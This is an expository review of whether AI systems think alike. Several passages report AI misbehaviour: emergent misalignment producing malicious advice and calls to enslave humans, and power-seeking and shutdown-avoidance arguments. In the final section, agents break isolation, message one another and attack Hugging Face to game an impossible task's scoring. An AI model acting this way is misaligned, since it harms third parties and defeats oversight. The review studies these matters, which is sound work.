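Two capable models will give many of the same answers because those answers are right, so shared mistakes are better evidence that the models are alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between accurate models.

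Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If two people who live far apart both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they may have made the mistake independently. Sydney is the country's largest city, and someone who knows a little about Australia is more likely to choose it than someone who knows nothing.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they made their mistakes independently. In simplified form, their measure is

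(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent and make the same mistake on about 1.3 per cent, so we would expect them to agree on about 65 per cent. If they agree on 80 per cent instead, they score about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

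Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Language models that marked other models' work also favoured models similar to themselves. A developer who uses one AI to check another may therefore miss mistakes that the two share.

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, a request with no right answer. They reported that the replies fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They found similar repetition across a large collection of open-ended requests.

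Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the replies about time and found that they did not fall into two clusters. They also objected that the original study had used replies to unrelated requests as its baseline. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, even if different people wrote them. Much of the reported sameness came from this choice of baseline, though some of it remained. Changing the models' instructions also reliably made the replies more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

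Shared preferences would matter more than shared metaphors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made language models choose between two outcomes, then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would account for each model's choices. Larger models' choices fitted such numbers better, and their utilities were more alike from one model to another. Some of the preferences were disturbing, including cases where a model valued AIs above people.

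But a forced choice produces an answer even from a system with no preference. Two models might choose alike because they were trained on the same opinions, even if neither acts on those opinions when given a task. The results are better evidence of a shared pattern of answers than of shared goals.

### Like each other but unlike us

Networks share some mistakes that people don't usually make. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference could make a network misclassify it. Many of these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, while people still saw a school bus as a school bus. But in a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, pictures designed to fool networks also influenced people who saw them for less than a tenth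 of a second.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, labelled them with the mistaken answer, and trained a new network on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network did far better than chance at recognising cats and dogs in unaltered pictures. The alterations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in photographs but that people don't notice. So networks can be alike because they have found the same patterns in the data, and still differ from people.

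Experiments with metamers, however, suggest that networks differ from one another. Metamers are inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with a natural picture or sound and created another input that produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network. When they matched a late stage, people and other networks often couldn't recognise the result, and the metamers that were hardest for other networks tended to be hardest for people too. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore.

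Networks can also behave alike while remaining different inside. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that learned to read handwritten digits after different training histories. They became about equally accurate, but their internal differences lasted through 50,000 updates of shared training. The result may not carry over to large networks, and the differences might have disappeared with more training.

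Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is evidence that separately trained models can differ in hidden ways. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to have some trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. With the owl-loving teacher, the student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. The effect generally disappeared if the teacher and the student came from different base models.

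They showed mathematically why a common starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight, and let *J*ᵀ be the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent toward those outputs, its weights change by a small multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and Δ is a positive multiple of |*J*Δ|², which is never negative, so the step can't move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the training data. This isn't guaranteed if the two models start from different weights.

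The mathematics doesn't show whether the student will move far enough for anyone to notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that reduces the computing needed for training by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. It focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI, whose models showed the effect most reliably, doesn't give details of how it trains them for customers. If the paper is right, the effect may be less general than it first appeared.

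### Shared origin or shared world

Two systems could resemble each other because they have similar designs, because they learned from the same data, because one learned from the other's output, or because both learned about the same world. Studies of existing systems rarely separate these causes. Most large language models are transformers, and their developers draw on much of the same web text. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples, mostly written with the help of its R1 model. If one of those models makes the same mistake as R1, it may have learned the mistake from R1, so we can't count the match as independent evidence that separately trained systems turn out alike.

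Design alone can make systems quite alike. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average score of 0.864 with one another on CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are. Trained models scored 0.612, so training made them less alike. This doesn't prove that the remaining likeness comes from their design, since training could have replaced the original likeness with a new one. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and in the stages before they settled on an answer. They may therefore process a question similarly but compute the answer differently.

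*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture family predicted how similar models were better than developer or data source did. Three of the four models grouped concepts that often occur together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models had mostly learned which words occur together in their training text, though the paper does not settle the question.

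In Koepke and colleagues' larger sets, networks of the same kind agreed much more closely than networks of different kinds. Shared data and design could explain this, while the structure of the world may explain the coarser agreement between pictures and text. But the coarser agreement is only indirect evidence of that structure, because people decided what to photograph and wrote the captions. If they photograph dogs more often than gravel and have many more words for dogs, both kinds of data will reflect human interests as well as the world.

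*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, cites proofs that several kinds of learning lead to the same representation if the data come from a suitable process and the network finds the best solution. It also cites a case where large networks become alike without learning, because random differences average out. The review adds that if networks mostly reflect their data, people who study language models may be learning about human language.

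Experiments could separate the causes by changing one at a time.

| Possible cause | A test |
|---|---|
| Design | Train different designs on the same data, and measure how alike they were before training |
| Data | Train the same design on collections with no material in common |
| One another's output | Train only on text from before chatbots were common, and see whether the likeness shrinks |
| The world | Build several artificial worlds with different laws, and give the systems in each world different sensors |

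In the last test, suppose one system in each world sees and another only hears. If the two systems in one world agree with each other more than with systems in the other worlds, and this holds for different designs, the world is probably responsible, since no human would have chosen or described what they perceived. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) takes a step toward this test by studying systems that predict how a situation will change after an action, which it says researchers have largely left unexplored.

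The answer matters most for an AI built in a new way, such as one that learned by trial and error in a simulation and never read a sentence. If today's systems are alike because of their common origin, what researchers have learned from language models may be of little use in understanding it. If they are alike because of the world, the new AI should at least sort things into some of the same broad groups, which would give an interpreter a starting point. Its preferences could still be very different from those of today's systems.

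Researchers could measure how much the new system had in common with familiar ones by showing it the same 1,024 pictures and counting the neighbours they shared. A low score would be a reason not to assume that methods developed for language models would work on it. A high score would be harder to interpret, since two networks can represent the same broad categories and still differ in the details that affect what they do.

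## What competence requires of any mind

Dolphins descend from land mammals, but they have much the same shape as fish because both have to move quickly through water. Minds may also face shared demands. Any mind that can do much in our world has to work with limited time, energy and materials, under the same laws of nature. Such a demand is a convergent pressure if it pushes minds toward the same features even when they share no ancestors, designers or training data.

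### Minsky's counting machines

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. His first reason, the economics principle, was that every intelligence needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage limited resources. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are about a quadrillion combinations, so a mind that remembered only whole scenes would hardly ever see the same one twice and would learn little from experience. A mind that picks out a tiger as an object can use what it learned from the last tiger, even if the light and the grass have changed.

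His second reason, the sparseness principle, was that some ideas are far simpler than any alternative with similar uses, so a mind that tries simple ideas first will find them. Minsky found an example when he and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to explore all possible Turing machines and got through the first few thousand. Some of the machines just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, again and again. Minsky regarded this counting as the seed of arithmetic. He thought a machine that counted differently would have to be so much more complicated that no brain was likely to imagine one before it had found many of the simple kind.

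Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but a shepherd who counted this way could lose six sheep without noticing. Minsky explained that few short sets of rules exist, and each has a vast number of consequences. Someone who changes one consequence will therefore rarely find another short set of rules that produces the changed version.

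The experiment covers only one idea and a few thousand machines written in one notation, and brains don't search for ideas by listing Turing machines. Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and conceded that they might apply only to fairly early stages of a mind's evolution, when it is still concerned with survival, communication and control over the physical world. Aliens who had gone far beyond this might care about things we couldn't understand, though he hoped we could still talk to them about how they keep account of space and time. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants. His case is therefore stronger for arithmetic than for the most advanced thoughts of a mind far beyond ours.

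### One world, different sciences

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought we could decode a message from another civilisation because we would share the universe, science and mathematics with its senders. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher called this the "one-world one-science" argument and rejected it. *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (Rescher, 1987) argues that science comes from an interaction between nature and investigators, to which both are essential. Aliens would investigate the same world as we do, but their science would differ from ours in its formulation, subjects and concepts. For example, intelligent creatures that lived in a dark ocean and sensed electric fields might know a great deal about salt and currents but have no astronomy, since they would never see a star.

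Rescher went further in *Extraterrestrial Science*. He argued that we must presume that, from our own position, we could no more understand the science of remote aliens than the human science of the remote future. This comparison still allows for gradual understanding. A scholar in 1700 could not have followed a paper on quantum mechanics, but his successors developed quantum mechanics from the physics of his time, step by step, in a little over two centuries.

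Sharing a technology wouldn't prove that two species share the ideas behind it. *Are Advanced Civilizations Likely?* (2011), a book chapter on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, warns against assuming that minds that perform alike also think alike. Ancient astronomers believed that a gigantic sphere carried the stars around an immobile Earth. Yet until long after Newton's death, their astronomy guided navigation as well as that of Copernicus and Newton. Aliens might likewise build radios while thinking about electromagnetism in a way we wouldn't recognise. But the two astronomies do equally well only at a limited range of tasks, and an engineer who relied on the ancient one would never get a probe to Mars. A mind that can do many different things is therefore less likely to have a mistaken picture of the world.

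Another doubt comes from the philosopher André Kukla, who argued that because no species knows all the truths of science, two accurate sciences might have nothing in common, and that we have no way to say how likely this is. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), an essay on his argument, replies that modern physics deals with things of every size, so a successful alien science would have to deal with some of the same things. The essay adds that aliens would probably have something like pain and would withdraw from what harmed them, which would give us a shared topic even before we discussed science.

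### How far to generalise

A mind that has learned something about one thing has to judge whether it also applies to others. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for how minds do this. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a green button will also peck buttons of similar colours, but less often the further they are from that green. According to Shepard, the tendency to generalise from one thing to another is

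*g*(*x*) = *e*^(−*kx*),

where *k* is a constant and *x* is the distance between the two things in "psychological space", a map on which things that the animal treats as similar lie close together. If the tendency falls to a half at some distance, it falls to a quarter at twice that distance and an eighth at three times. Shepard found this curve in data from people and pigeons, for things as different as colours, shapes and speech sounds. He worked out each map from the animals' own responses, but his method assumed only that they generalise less at greater distances, so the shape of the curve was still a discovery.

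He then argued that any sensible learner should follow the same curve. His argument for one dimension, such as shades from blue to green, goes as follows.

1. The pigeon doesn't know which shades bring food. It assumes that they form an unbroken range, which has some width *s* and includes the shade it pecked.
2. The range could extend to either side of that shade. The chance that it also includes a shade at distance *x* is 1 − *x*/*s*, or zero if *x* is greater than *s*.
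3. The pigeon doesn't know the width either, so we average over all widths greater than *x*, weighting each by its probability density *p*(*s*). This gives *g*(*x*) = ∫ *p*(*s*)(1 − *x*/*s*) d*s*.
4. If *p*(*s*) = *k*²*se*^(−*ks*), the average is exactly *e*^(−*kx*). Shepard showed that many other plausible choices of *p* give nearly the same curve.

All the animals he studied share ancestors, so the data alone can't show that the law would hold for a mind of separate origin. The derivation is better evidence, because none of its premises are about brains or evolution. But it assumes that things with the same consequences lie close together, which isn't always true. For example, if you know that one telephone number belongs to a dentist, you have learned nothing about who has the next one.

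Many things also don't fit naturally on a map with a few dimensions. In 2003 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi extended Shepard's law to such things by measuring distance as the length of the shortest program that turns a description of one thing into a description of the other, and back. A tune and the same tune in a higher key may differ in every note, but they are close by this measure because "raise every note by two semitones" is a short instruction. They proved that a form of the law still holds with a probability approaching one, provided the probabilities of confusing one thing with another are computable. As in the length-weighted prior, each extra bit of program has roughly the effect of multiplying by a constant. But no program can calculate these distances exactly in every case, so the extended law is hard to test.

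The law specifies the shape of the curve but not which things a mind treats as similar. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that look plain to us, so a bee and a person could both follow the law and still differ on which flowers are alike. An observer would have to find out what a new mind treats as similar, much as researchers compare which items are neighbours in two networks' representations.

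### Recovering a world model from choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. He thought that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to one's surroundings, without any internal picture of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must learn such a picture to be competent at a wide enough range of multi-step tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each possible next state of the world is, given the current state and the action taken.

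Their agents receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can have up to *n* steps, which the agent must complete in order, and it can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. According to the theorem, the agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* of each true probability *P*, with

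|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. We don't know this, but we have a robot that is as good as possible at achieving its goals.

1. We tell the robot that it will pull the lever ten times, and offer it two goals. It succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, or if the door opens more than *r* times, but it has to decide which of these to pursue.
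2. We start with *r* = 0. The door is almost certain to open at least once, so the robot pursues "more than 0".
3. We raise *r* by one at a time and watch the robot's actions to see which goal it pursues. At *r* = 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times, so the robot still pursues "more". At *r* = 7, the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot switches.
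4. A switch at seven means that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. If the robot pulled the lever a thousand times, we could narrow this to a range of about a thousandth.
5. We do the same for every action in every state.

A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. But long goals can make up for a high failure rate. If δ is 0.9, the robot may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet with goals of a thousand steps the estimate would still be within about 0.065 of the true 0.7.

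The theorem is much weaker for rare events. With goals of a thousand steps and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate for an event with a probability of one in 10,000 could be wrong by about 0.0005, nearly five times the event's actual probability. A very capable agent might therefore not know that a rare accident was possible.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. A robot that wants the door to open on its next pull needs to know which lever works best, but not how often it works. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody can use its choices to put any limits on the individual probabilities.

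Richens and colleagues assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to cases where the last two assumptions fail. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in an invented world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they failed completely at some goals. But the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals.

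An agent can "contain" a world model in this sense without having anything inside it that looks like one. A table listing the best action for every goal and situation would contain a world model, because someone could work out the probabilities from its entries. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent uses the model to plan. Two agents could therefore store the same knowledge in unrelated ways, which is consistent with the difference in formulation that Rescher expected.

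Even so, the theorem is evidence against minds being unknowable to one another. It applies to competent agents of any origin or design, and the method requires no access to their internal workings. But whoever uses the method has to describe goals in terms of states the agent can also tell apart, and the agent has to pursue the goals it receives. An agent that deliberately chose the less likely goal could mislead the questioner about what it knew.

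### What competence leaves open

A firefighter and an arsonist both need to know how fire spreads. The world-model theorem likewise requires an agent to be good at achieving the goals it is given, whatever it might prefer if left alone. Richens and colleagues note that one can try to work out an agent's world model, goal or choices from the other two. Their method infers the world model from the goal and the choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the world model and the choices, though it generally requires observing the agent's best choices in several environments. Someone who knows only the choices must work out both the goal and the world model, much as Davidson's interpreter must work out a stranger's beliefs and meanings together.

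Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) explains this as the view that nothing in the nature of intelligence makes an agent want some things rather than others, so a superintelligence might want only to make paperclips or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, since a mind with no concept of money, for example, can't want to be rich. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are, and Gallow grants that an AI trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the countless other possible goals.

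If the thesis is true, an observer can infer much less about what a competent mind wants than about what it has to represent. But what a mind has to represent depends partly on its goals, so an AI that only plays chess, for example, can ignore the weather.

### Different ends, similar means

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's prediction that many agents would seek the same means, such as resources, whatever their final goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would tend to improve themselves, preserve their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented this. Bostrom later gave a similar list. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will probably make more of them if it stays on and has plenty of metal, and an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of π also needs to stay on.

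In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we shuffle its values for the four states in every possible way, the switched-off state has the highest value in a quarter of the cases, and staying on is best in the rest. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open in this way. "Most" here means most of the shuffled versions, so the result is a kind of counting argument and doesn't show which goals training will produce.

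Gallow objects that something may be valuable to have even if it isn't rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help many people achieve their goals, but few of them try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also makes this distinction. To find out what a rational agent would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, and supposes that the value she places on each way the world could go is random and independent of all the others. If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices.

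- **Less left to chance.** If Sia has several options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one with a predictable result. The value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible results, so it is less often extremely high or extremely low.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can still get either. There are three possible outcomes, and only one involves changing her desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
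- **More choices later.** Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, which she sees on successive days. She takes the first only if she prefers it to the other four, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she waits.

These biases don't give Sia a general tendency to survive or gather resources. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so the third bias makes her more likely to play. Becoming more intelligent could also leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would do afterwards. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

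Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that how much Sia values one world is independent of how much she values any other. She might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one that differs only in having 1,001. With values like these, extra metal would help her only by giving her more choices. But people usually worry about goals that involve getting more of something, and resources help with nearly all of these. Both results therefore depend on how Gallow and Turner's group spread probability over possible goals, and developers don't choose goals for AIs by either method.

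Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. If a paperclip-making AI presses a button that makes it want staples instead, it no longer has the goal of making paperclips, so it isn't being irrational when it makes staples. A defender of Bostrom could reply that the AI still wants paperclips *before* it presses the button, when it can foresee that pressing will mean fewer of them. An agent that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips wouldn't press it. The dispute is partly about whether a rational agent must choose this way, or need only take the means to whatever goals it has at the time.

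Others question how far convergence would go. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making success more probable, and doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous version. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. They say exactly how strong the arguments are is still under investigation.

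If many kinds of AI do turn out to seek resources, people will know to take some precautions, such as limiting an AI's access to money and computers, even when they don't know its final goal. Such an AI would be easier to predict but no more benign.

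## How well actual AI systems have been predicted and understood

If AI systems were arbitrary draws from an infinity of minds, attempts to predict them would do no better than guessing. Researchers have now made enough attempts to test this. They have been best at forecasting averages over many tasks, worse at single answers, and worst at what a system does when someone trains or uses it in a new way.

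### Averages over many tasks

The earliest successes were in forecasting how well language models predict text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the average penalty for wrong predictions in networks of many sizes, and found that it fell along a smooth curve, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in the computing used for training. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final penalty from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. But people can't work out from the average penalty whether a model can draft a contract, and OpenAI conceded that some abilities were still hard to forecast.

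The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI ability more directly. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen along a straight line by about 14 points a year. Thirteen models set a record between then and June 2026, all within 2.2 points of the line, or about eight weeks' progress.

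Epoch fitted the line to those same 13 models, so some of this closeness comes from the fitting. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test. Epoch's line, based on data from 1 September 2026, gives a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model released on 3 September, with a 90 per cent chance that the score would be between 162.0 and 170.8. OpenAI began releasing Astra that day, and it scored 167 on Epoch's index.

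A line like this can fail when developers change their methods. Before September 2024, the best score was rising by only about six points a year. Extending that older line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The change came with reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its forecasts against later data. On three of the four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. Progress did not change pace on the fourth measure, which uses unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer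 can check the answers and developers can easily reward the right ones.

A single index can also hide differences between abilities, so two models with the same overall score may be good at different things. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the scale into four and estimates that models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, but that human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

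### What the experts expected

People have been less successful at forecasting how quickly the best systems will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the hardest in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

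A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for three different problems in total. If a model had a 14 per cent chance of solving each problem, it would solve five or more about one time in 20. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but 15 problems are too few to show how far wrong the experts were.

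Knowing the field doesn't seem to help people forecast much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions about AI and other risks whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts did about as well overall as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. In another paper, the institute found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests.

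Some forecasts have been about right or too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' predictions for 2025 were, on the whole, about right on test scores. They underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. A forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence expected somewhat higher test scores than models achieved in 2025, and much less revenue than AI companies earned.

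These forecasts depend on how much money developers spend and which methods they try, so they test how well people know the industry more than how well they know any particular mind.

### Which questions a model will get right

An existing model's average score is little help in predicting whether it will succeed at a particular task. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest.

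*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates both AI models and the questions used to test them. Its 18 scales measure the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or keeping track of what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. After checking that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, the researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

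They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the demand of 4 on the second scale is far above its ability of 2. This gap also gives a simple explanation of the failure, although it doesn't describe what happens inside the model.

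To make their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program on the ratings, on another rating for how hard the answer would be to guess, and on each model's past results. We can measure the program's accuracy by pairing each question a model got right with each one it got wrong, and finding the share of pairs in which the program gave the first question a better chance. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and a perfect forecaster would score 1.

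| Questions in the test | Accuracy | Average error in the stated chances |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From new collections of tests | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The program can therefore predict quite reliably how many questions out of a hundred a model will get right, but it is often wrong about a particular question. On familiar tasks, GPT-4o was the most predictable model, at 0.88. Predictability was below 0.8 for Babbage and Davinci, the weakest models in the study, partly because they often repeated the question instead of answering it. More capable systems aren't always harder to predict, at least when the forecast is about whether they will succeed.

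Forecasts for reasoning models were less accurate on new collections of tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training questions covered too few combinations of demands, and too few of the questions were hard for the best models. If so, better data would improve the forecasts. Other researchers have reused the scales, and *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a much larger test.

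### What ordinary people expect

Most people who use AI have no such program, so they generalise from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

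For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their minds. When they did, they did so consistently enough that a program could predict the change from the text of the questions. For example, people may think that a model that can do college physics can also do elementary arithmetic, but not that it knows anything about Japanese literature. This would be reasonable if the model were a person.

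Vafa and colleagues explain how such expectations can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. People who try the first may correctly decide to use it only for arithmetic. People who try the second may conclude that it can do any mathematics, and use it for single-variable calculus, which it gets wrong. In the researchers' tests, when avoiding mistakes was especially important, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions that people would choose to give them.

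Later work suggests that the way models write adds to the problem. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how likely language models' answers were to be right, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by the probabilities it had already assigned to its answers.

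### Narrow training, broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a result that surprised most of the field. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. When they asked the retrained model about subjects other than programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions they had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. They called this emergent misalignment.

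Betley and colleagues came across it by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many would have said they had expected the results.

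Another of their experiments helps explain the results. They trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but the user in each example asked for it in order to teach a class on computer security. That model didn't become hostile. The harm seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant, not from the code. In the writing that language models learn from, a programmer who secretly puts flaws in a client's software is usually malicious in other ways too.

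In June 2025 a team at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, which they associated with a "toxic persona", that became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. They could largely reverse the misalignment by training a model on a few hundred harmless examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well it would answer each question afterwards. Developers might use this to decide which subjects to check, but only if they already suspected a problem.

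### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are language models that can take actions on a computer. Some of the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate.

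According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received unintentionally impossible tasks and started looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

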